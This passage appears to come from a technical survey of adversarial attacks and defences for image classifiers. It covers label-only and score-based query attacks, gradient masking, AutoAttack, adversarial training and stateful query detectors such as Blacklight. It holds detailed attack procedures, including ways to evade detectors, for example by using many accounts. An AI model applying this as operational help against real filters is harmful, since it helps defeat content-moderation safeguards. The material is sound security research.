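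In the cat-and-dog plane, test moves from (3, 4) keep the label if they go right and lose it if they go left. Reversing the moves that lose it makes all the moves point right, and their upward and downward parts cancel. The first step is as long as the current distance to the cat, 5, and leads to (8, 4). The line from there to the cat crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5). The first round thus reduces the distance from 5 to 3.35, and a second reduces it to 3.11, close to the minimum of 3.

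With real images, v is much less accurate. The first round uses 100 test moves, which for an image with 150,528 pixel values gives v a cosine of about 0.02 with the true direction, similar to the NES estimates made from scores. At the boundary, a label is nearly as informative as a score, because it shows whether even a tiny move has raised or lowered the score. This is true only at the boundary, so the attack has to find it again in every round, which takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet photograph with the paper's settings. The search always stops slightly on the wanted side, where more test moves succeed than fail, and the attack subtracts the average of φ to reduce the resulting error.

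They tested both attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 victim. The table gives the median ℓ₂ distance from the original.

| Queries | Boundary, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

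HopSkipJump produced images closer to the original with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks still needed far more queries than untargeted ones, and HopSkipJump's targeted images were farther from the original after 20,000 queries than its untargeted images were after 1,000. On CIFAR-10, its targeted attack matched white-box distances with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on ImageNet it did not match them even with 25,000.

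Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) refine label-only attacks in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. They search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, using momentum and estimating the slope slightly ahead of the current direction. They prove that the gap to the best distance shrinks as 1/T² over T rounds, so doubling the rounds cuts the bound on the gap to a quarter. The proof relies on standard assumptions from optimisation theory, which a real network's boundary may not satisfy.

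*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) questions the usual practice of counting all queries equally. For instance, an attacker probing a filter for banned pictures might lose their account if the filter catches too many of their submissions.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can simplify the search by moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount r. The attacker then only has to find the sign of each change. RayS, a 2020 attack, starts with every sign positive and flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip if the label changes at a smaller r than before. Measuring that r by binary search takes about ten queries for each flip.

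In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) observed that the attacker only needs to know which of two flips is better. Suppose the best r so far is 0.40, and the two flips give sign patterns that would change the label at 0.33 and 0.26. The attack tests both patterns at 0.40, where both fool the victim, then at 0.20, where neither does, and then at 0.30, where only the second does. It keeps the second pattern with r = 0.30, after six queries and without locating either boundary.

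The best r to test is one at which each pattern has a 50% chance of success. The two results then differ half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on average, or four queries. In the experiments, the version that chooses r this way needed between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

With ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, this version fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.3% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a median of 273 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8%, with a median of 721. HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7%, which is hard to reconcile with its original tests, where half the altered photographs were within 0.017 of the originals after 5,000 queries. Those tests used different trained networks, and the settings may have differed too, so the comparison with RayS is more reliable.

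Both attacks start by brightening the whole image uniformly, which is a poor first guess. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which computes a better starting pattern from the image itself, without any queries. It splits the image into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies between them, and generates noise with the same mix of frequencies. The signs of this noise form the starting pattern. On ResNet-50, the label changed at an average r of 0.078 along such a pattern, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern. The attack then flips whole runs of equal signs, because cutting across them mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

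The better start helps most when few queries are allowed. With ε = 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of 200 ImageNet photographs within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. With 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. With the same query limit, DPAttack changed Google Cloud Vision's answer for every test image, using 19 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. These attacks are untargeted, so on a service with thousands of overlapping labels, a switch between two near-synonyms could count as a success.

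Adversarial training reduced both the success rates and the differences between attacks. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% to 22.5% of images within 1,000 queries, RayS on 20.5% and ADBA on 20.0%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also explain why flipping blocks works. By their bound, an attack that chose sign patterns purely at random could need about 15 trillion of them on a CIFAR-10 image to have an even chance of reaching a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with the gradient. Flipping ever smaller blocks instead gradually approaches the sign pattern that FGSM would use, provided the attack seldom picks the wrong block. But FGSM almost never produced a chosen label in Carlini and Wagner's tests, which suggests that block flipping is much less suited to targeted attacks.

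### Finding a way to the chosen label

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave RayS random target labels on ImageNet. RayS reached none of them in 5,000 queries, even with ε = 0.2, more than three times the usual 16/255.

Starting from a photograph of the target class, as the Boundary Attack does, only partly solves the problem. The signs of the pixel differences between a cat picture and a dog picture give the direction in which each value has to move, but not how far, so following them may never produce an image classified as "dog". On ImageNet, sign patterns from a photograph of the target class reached that class at some distance in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for patterns from a photograph of an unrelated class.

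GuidedRay makes many altered copies of the target photograph by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or adding noise. It turns each copy into a sign pattern and tests the pattern with one query. Once a pattern produces the target label, the attack refines it by flipping blocks, as RayS does. With one target photograph and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump. The rate rose to 77.4% with 30 target photographs, so using a varied set of starting images helped far more than switching from HopSkipJump to GuidedRay.

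On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, adversarial training cut GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries from 81.0% to 5.7%. No other attack in that test exceeded 1.3%.

### Contract And Conquer

An attacker using any of these methods may spend the whole query budget and find nothing. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose an attack that, under certain assumptions, must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. It returns to the idea of a substitute trained on the victim's labels, but trains it around a single image:

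1. Query the victim for the labels of 299 images similar to the original, and train a small surrogate on these and the original.
2. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate within an allowed region around the original.
3. Send the result to the victim. If the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate, stop.
4. If not, add the image and the victim's label to the training set, shrink the region around that image, and train a new surrogate.

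The new region extends from the latest image by t = 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts. Let R be the radius of the first region, m half the smallest lead that the surrogate gives the victim's label on any training image, and γ the fastest rate at which the surrogate's outputs can change. The attack then succeeds after at most n − 1 rounds, where n is the first number for which

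tⁿ⁻¹ ≤ m / (γR).

The proof uses two successive attempts, z₁ and z₂. The surrogate has learned the victim's label for z₁. Once the region is small enough, the surrogate's outputs change too little between z₁ and z₂ to alter the label, so it gives z₂ that label too. But z₂ fools the surrogate, so the label is wrong, which means the victim had already misclassified z₁. The same reasoning applies to a chosen label if every white-box attack reaches that label.

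The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The surrogate must match the victim on every training image with a lead of more than 2m, its rate of change must stay below γ, and the white-box attack must succeed on every new surrogate inside the shrinking region. Chistyakova and Pautov call the first and third practically verifiable, but an attacker can check the third only by running the attack. If the victim labels the whole region correctly, each surrogate learns the correct label for the latest attempt, until the region contains no more mistakes for the attack to find and the third assumption fails. The lemma therefore does not guarantee success against a victim that has no adversarial examples in the region.

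The bound can also exceed a realistic query budget. With R = 0.125, as in the experiments, and illustrative values of m = 0.25 and γ = 100, the bound is 390 rounds. The ImageNet experiments had a budget of 500 queries, and the first training set used 300 of them, leaving 200.

In those experiments, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 100 photographs using only labels, with an average of 488 queries. HopSkipJump also scored 100%, because the count included changes of any size. The average ℓ∞ change is a more useful comparison. It was 0.153 for Contract And Conquer and 0.361 for the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump. But 0.153 is more than twice the usual budget and larger than the stated starting radius of 0.125, so in at least some runs the attack must have searched outside the region that the guarantee covers.

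## Square Attack and defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking, the weakness that Papernot and colleagues found in defensive distillation, was common in later defences. A masked model looks safe in any test that relies on its gradients, but an attack that doesn't use gradients can show that it is vulnerable.

A model with a single input value is enough to show the effect. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1, the score is x − 0.5, and the model answers "cat" if the score is zero or more and "dog" if it is negative. At x = 0.53 the slope of the score is 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 lowers x to 0.48 and the answer becomes "dog". Now the defender rounds x down to the nearest tenth and subtracts 0.45 instead. The new model gives the same answer as the old one for every x, so it has the same adversarial examples. But its score is now flat except where it jumps at each tenth.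 The slope at 0.53 is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

The attacker can get around this by using the unrounded model as a surrogate to compute the direction. Random guessing also works, because a fifth of the values within the budget lie below 0.5. Measuring the slope with queries fails if the test change is small, since 0.529 and 0.531 get the same score. A black-box attack that relies on tiny differences, such as NES, can therefore fail on a masked model just as a white-box attack does.

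### Logits that are too large

Defensive distillation hid the gradient inside the softmax. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out the arithmetic. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓJ(x, y) = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓZ_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ · ∇ₓZᵢ.

When p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and all the terms nearly vanish. A defender can multiply all the logits by a large constant, which causes this without changing any predicted label. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 5 higher. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.0067. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the difference to 500 and lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

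Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again.

### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can also mask the gradient if the attack used in training is too weak. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs altered by a single gradient step toward the least likely class. The network resisted single-step attacks. They expected it to resist black-box attackers as well, because images made by multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models.

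*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested that expectation on 10,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Images | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
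| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attack using the trained network's own gradient raised its error rate only 4.6 percentage points above the rate on clean images. Adversarial images computed on four other networks, without any access to the trained one, raised it to between 35.2% and 36.3%. Near a clean image, the network's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. The attack in the last row uses half the perturbation budget on random signs before computing its only gradient, and it caused more errors than two ordinary gradient steps, which caused 58.3%.

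Training had rewarded the network for low loss on single-step images, which it could achieve either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface around each training image so that the single step produces a harmless image. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the bending. Single-step images made on the trained network were weak against other networks too. They caused a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's gradients pointed the wrong way, but unlike those on the staircase, they had not shrunk. Their average length was 0.17, up from 0.10 in the ordinary network.

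Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy in the same paper, includes adversarial images made using other networks whose parameters stay fixed, so the network in training cannot make those images weaker. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate on images transferred from networks it had not trained against was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after single-step adversarial training and 44.4% with no defence. The ensemble-trained network had an error rate of 20.2% on clean images. It came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 contest in which attackers could neither see nor query the defences.

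White-box attackers who took several steps, or took a random step first, still succeeded about as often as before. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to stop attackers who transfer images from another network, and they warned that an attacker who could query the defended network for its scores might estimate the gradient and succeed.

### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences against iterated attacks, and many defences seemed to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attackers but lacked a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masking the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's inventors had set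 for attackers.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, works like the staircase in the earlier example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. In the original tests, however, adversarial images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced each step with a ramp when computing the gradient. In the one-value example, this means treating the staircase as a line with a slope of 1. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than the 47% they measured for a network with adversarial training and no encoding.

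Other defences used randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, which reduced accuracy to zero and made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time. Another group of defences passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. One of these, PixelDefend, uses an image generator to clean up the input. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9% when the attackers left the cleaning step out of the gradient calculation.

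Both of the defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training. The researchers could not push either defence's accuracy below what its paper claimed, although one paper had claimed only about 15%.

They also listed signs that should make a defender suspect a hidden gradient. A single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient descent missed. A larger perturbation budget may not increase the success rate, or an unlimited one may fall short of 100%, even though an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with a different one.

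### Random squares

The tricks that broke these defences had to fit each one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a score-based attack that needs no such fitting because it uses neither gradients nor estimates of them. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Its loss is the correct class's lead over the strongest rival,

L(x′) = F_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠y Fᵢ(x′),

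where Fᵢ is the score that the victim returns for class i. The attack has succeeded once L is negative. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full budget ε, choosing at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign and set every value in the square to the original value plus or minus ε.
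3. Query the victim. Keep the new square if L is lower than before, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square Attack keeps every value at the edge of the budget, except where that would take it outside the valid range, so it searches only over signs. Flipping a sign moves the value by 2ε, or 0.1 with the usual ε of 0.05. This is large enough to cross the flat steps and small bumps that make the local gradient unreliable.

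On ImageNet, each square at first covers 5% of the picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the square is 50 pixels wide at the start, 25 after 50 rounds, 13 after 1,000 and 3 at the end.

Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter reads a small square patch, and a change affects a filter most when it covers the whole patch. If an attack alters 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3, a 6-by-6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14, and a 3-by-12 strip covers 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square is the best shape in this respect, then measured the benefit on ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and giving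 each square one sign per colour cut it to 73. The stripes mostly helped with easy images, reducing the median from 26 queries to 11.

At ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. SignHunter, the next best by average queries, needed 471, 129 and 95, or 1.8 to 3 times as many. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the photographs. At the much smaller ε of 4/255, the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, but the average rose to 652 queries.

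These figures are for untargeted attacks. Reaching a randomly chosen label on Inception v3 took 4,584 queries on average, 23 times as many as reaching any wrong label, although the attack succeeded on every image. The researchers also had to change the loss to cross-entropy on the chosen label, which takes all the classes into account at once. With 999 rival classes, the strongest rival keeps changing, and a square that lowers one rival's score can cancel the effect of another square.

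### Where it beat white-box attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran the attack on defended networks that had been hard to fool with gradient-based attacks. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images a network still labels correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Victim and budget | PGD | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ℓ₂ budget of 2.5 | 36.0% after 100 restarts | 2.4% |
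| Logit pairing on MNIST, ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 62.4% in one run, 4.1% after 10,000 | 6.1% in one run |
| Post-averaging on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.4% | 15.8% |
| Post-averaging on ImageNet, 8/255 | 76.1% | 0.4% |

Logit pairing trains a network to give different images similar logits, and post-averaging averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. The post-averaging results are the most damaging, because it seemed to protect three quarters of ImageNet photographs but actually protected almost none.

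A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can run any black-box attack on it, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. When Square Attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the cause is usually misleading gradients. Against logit pairing, for example, PGD found the adversarial examples only after 10,000 random restarts.

If Square Attack beats a white-box attack by only a small margin, that is weaker evidence that the defence hides its gradient. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack left 92.58% robust accuracy, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier white-box attack. A gap of that size may only mean that the white-box attack needed more restarts. Surviving Square Attack is also little evidence that a defence is robust, because the attack is usually weaker than a good gradient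 attack on an unmasked network.

### AutoAttack

Because attacks can fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, which large logits can mask. The other uses a loss that large logits cannot mask,

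DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ ),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack is the fourth, with 5,000 queries, and the only one that never uses a gradient.

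AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, but two of its attacks target specific wrong classes. They try, in turn, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On colour photographs, the targeted form of the DLR attack beat the untargeted form on 35 of 36 networks, in one case reducing robust accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%.

Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 networks from published defences without a random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The individual attacks can behave very differently, as they do on four CIFAR-10 networks with defences by Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues. The perturbation budget for these networks is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

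| Robust accuracy | Mądry | Atzmon | Xiao | Pang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% | 89.48% |
| PGD with DLR, targeted | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% | 0.00% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% | 35.82% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% | 0.00% |
| Claimed in the original paper | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

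On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks gave similar results and Square Attack was weaker, which is the normal pattern. On Xiao and colleagues' network, Square Attack was stronger than the gradient attacks. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, and so did not succeed on a single image. Without Square Attack, the test would have substantially overestimated this defence. For Pang and colleagues' network, changing the loss was enough to expose the problem.

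Atzmon and colleagues' network, the one with oversized logits, was still about 40% robust once the attacker got around them. Gradient masking and real robustness can therefore exist in the same network.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training with PGD has held up against both kinds of attack because it changes where the adversarial examples are. It looks for network parameters θ that

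minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the worst loss anywhere within the budget. If training brings that worst loss down far enough, there is no wrong answer left for an attacker to find, whether with gradients, scores or labels. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a network could in principle still learn to mislead it. But that is harder than misleading FGSM, because PGD begins at a random point and computes a new gradient at every step.

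The transfer and query results in earlier sections support this. The adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark blocked nearly all targeted transfers, and Krone and colleagues' score-based attack did no better than white-box PGD against another adversarially trained network.

Adversarial training protects a network only against changes like those it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was trained on changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and it keeps 88.50% accuracy when AutoAttack uses that budget. In the earlier table, Square Attack reduced a network trained by the same method to 2.4% accuracy using an ℓ₂ budget, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels.

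Training also becomes much slower, since ten PGD steps per image require roughly eleven times as many gradient computations. Once trained, the network is less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for all 186 networks in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy | Gap to ordinary networks of the same or similar design |
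| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.44% | 87.49% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.12% | 66.61% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 46.69% | 73.12% | 8.5 points |

The gaps for the two CIFAR datasets are approximate, because Bunzel often had to use the accuracy of a related design. All the ImageNet comparisons use the exact design.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the July 2026 survey by Amini and colleagues has 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. An attacker with the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries run only to 2024, so progress at the top of this leaderboard seems to have slowed.

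Even multi-step adversarial training can produce some gradient masking. *TRADES* became a standard method after 2019, but later work by Li and colleagues, cited in the robustness-testing review *Auto-ART* (2026), found masking in TRADES under certain training settings. TRADES still held up better than post-averaging. In Croce and Hein's test, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES kept 53.08% robust accuracy, 3.35 points less than originally reported, and Square Attack on its own was weaker than the gradient attacks. Each network trained with TRADES therefore has to be checked for masking.

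### Reinforcement learning as a defence in 2026

A defence from June 2026 shows most of the symptoms on the 2018 list. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Half the time, the training procedure replaces the guess with a random label. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same design with ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%.

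The budget alone makes the 55.77% suspicious. The researchers allowed an ℓ₂ change of 7.0, which is 14 times the ℓ₂ budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image, that is about 32 brightness levels per value. A working attack with that budget should defeat nearly any network of this kind.

Transferred images confirm the suspicion. PGD images made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Images made on the reinforcement-learning network were weak against every network, leaving even the undefended one with 48.45% accuracy, much as Tramèr and colleagues had seen with single-step training. AutoAttack also removed the reinforcement-learning network's advantage. After AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, the reinforcement-learning network had 16.71% accuracy and the ordinary one 15.42%. The reported figures for Square Attack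 are 11.96% and 11.6%.

Zou and colleagues traced the effect to the path that PGD takes. On the ordinary network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps added up. On the defended network it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the last, and the gradients were also much shorter. The researchers acknowledge that the method hides adversarial examples without removing them and is not enough alone, but they still see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to go beyond standard PGD. That benefit is small when an attacker can transfer adversarial images from an ordinary network, which took the researchers 20 minutes to train, compared with about 300 minutes for the defended one.

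Their stronger claim is about combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combination kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. The corresponding figures were 32.41% and 19.55% in the Square Attack column, and 30.88% and 9.53% on images transferred from the ordinary network. Gradient masking cannot easily explain the gains against transferred images and random squares, so the combination probably does add some real robustness.

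It is uncertain how much reinforcement learning adds, because the comparison is with a weak form of adversarial training. Both versions trained on single-step FGSM images with a budget of 3/255, which without reinforcement learning gave no protection from PGD (4.96% accuracy). The combined network also still shows signs of gradient masking, since its accuracy was 48.63% when PGD used its own gradients but only 30.88% on the transferred images. A fairer test would compare it with multi-step adversarial training at the same budget and include an adaptive attack, such as one that starts from a transferred image and continues with random squares. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for their method to future work.

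## Defences for a model that can only be queried

Adversarial training protects a model even from attackers who have a copy of it, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An operator who keeps the model on private servers may not need that much protection, because attackers cannot access the model's gradients and must either send many queries or submit an image made on another model. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, argue that such an operator should stop the attacks it can by controlling how people use the service, and train the model against the rest.

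### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A query-based attack sends many slightly different versions of one image and compares the answers, which honest users seldom do. A stateful detector records past queries to detect this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea. Its detector kept a separate history for each account and flagged the account when a new image was too close to its nearest neighbours in that history. This does little against an attacker with several accounts. In an example from *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), the detector caught 6 of an attacker's 328 queries and the model answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

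Blacklight ignores accounts and checks every query against all recent ones:

1. Add a secret random value to each pixel value, wrapping around at the top of the brightness range, and round the result down to a multiple of 50 brightness levels.
2. Write the image as one long row of values and slide a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
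3. Compute a hash of each window, a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes and that nobody can feasibly reverse.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with an earlier one. Otherwise, pass the original, unrounded image to the model.

The coarse rounding makes near-copies match. In the NES attack on Inception v3, the two queries in a pair typically differed by about 0.4 of a brightness level in each pixel value. A difference that small changes the rounded value only about 1% of the time, so a window of 50 values has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of staying the same. The two fingerprints would share about 30 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight would reject the second query.

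Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four datasets, with random target labels, a perturbation budget of 0.05 for most attacks and up to 100,000 queries per image. The table gives their ImageNet results for the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries needed | Queries flagged | Queries before detection | Success with Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
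| NES with scores | 99% | 11,201 | 99.4% | 2 | 0% |
| NES with labels only | 20% | 63,492 | 98.2% | 2 | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 98.7% | 7 | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 95.1% | 42 | 0% |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four datasets, and no attack succeeded when the flagged queries were rejected. The share of queries flagged matters more than the speed of the first detection, because an attacker can keep querying after a rejection. If 99.4% of queries are flagged and rejected, an NES attack of 11,201 queries would get only about 67 answers. The Boundary Attack's queries are harder to detect because its early images differ more from one another. On the three datasets of small images, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries, but the attack failed even with a million queries.

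Blacklight rejects an honest user's query when two pictures look too similar. The false-alarm rate was 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs, an average of 0.37% on sets of 80,000 Flickr photographs that shared a search term, and 1.74% on frames from videos of celebrities' faces. Li and colleagues had first removed exact duplicates from the Flickr and video sets, including 5.7% of the video frames. Blacklight would flag exact duplicates too, but an operator could safely repeat the earlier answer, since it gives an attacker nothing new.

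Li and colleagues quote a volume of 300 million images a day for Facebook. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.37% would mean about 1.1 million wrongly rejected pictures daily, which is one reason they reject single queries instead of banning accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) treats the conflict between detection and false alarms as inherent to stateful defences and derives upper bounds on the detection rate.

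Fingerprints need comparatively little storage, at 1.6 kilobytes each or about 2 gigabytes for a million. Checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million fingerprints takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, while the classifier itself takes 50. The 2019 detector took 12 seconds when Li and colleagues pooled a million queries into one account. The operator still has to delete the stored fingerprints from time to time, after which new queries can't be matched to the earlier ones. With daily resets, an attacker who paused after every rejection would need about three years to finish one image.

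### Using the model's answers as a second check

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that later work found similarity detectors weaker against attackers who adapt to them. The paper also addresses the false alarms caused by harmless queries that look alike, such as stills from a security camera. Unlike the camera, an attacker chooses the next picture based on the model's last answer.

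Their detector has two stages. The first groups similar queries, with a looser threshold than Blacklight could use on its own. Once a group has 15 queries, the second stage tracks the probability the model gives to the first image's label. It applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones, and flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025. The operator can do this even if users see only labels, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

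Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of image sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences each detector flagged.

| Detector | Attacks | Random photographs | Noisy copies of one image | Camera stills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, retuned by Lee and colleagues | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
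| Two-stage detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Similarity alone could not separate attacks from camera stills at either setting. The second stage separated them, but the stills came from only a few cameras, and a slowly changing scene might also produce probabilities that depend on earlier ones.

In a separate test that mixed attack queries with benign ones, the two-stage detector caught nearly all the attack queries on ImageNet, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.06. Blacklight caught 91%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.42. These false-alarm rates are not comparable with Blacklight's original 0.37%, partly because the test contained many camera stills. The paper also defines the rate in one place as the share of flagged queries that are benign, whereas Li and colleagues measured the share of benign queries that Blacklight flagged.

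The detector needed at most about 25 megabytes of memory for sequences of roughly 30,000 ImageNet queries, while Blacklight's fingerprints for the same number would take about 48 megabytes. But the second stage has to collect evidence before it can flag an attack, and detection took an average of 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. Some untargeted attacks finish sooner, and Square Attack can succeed on its first query, when a detector has no earlier query to compare it with.

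### Noisy or reduced answers

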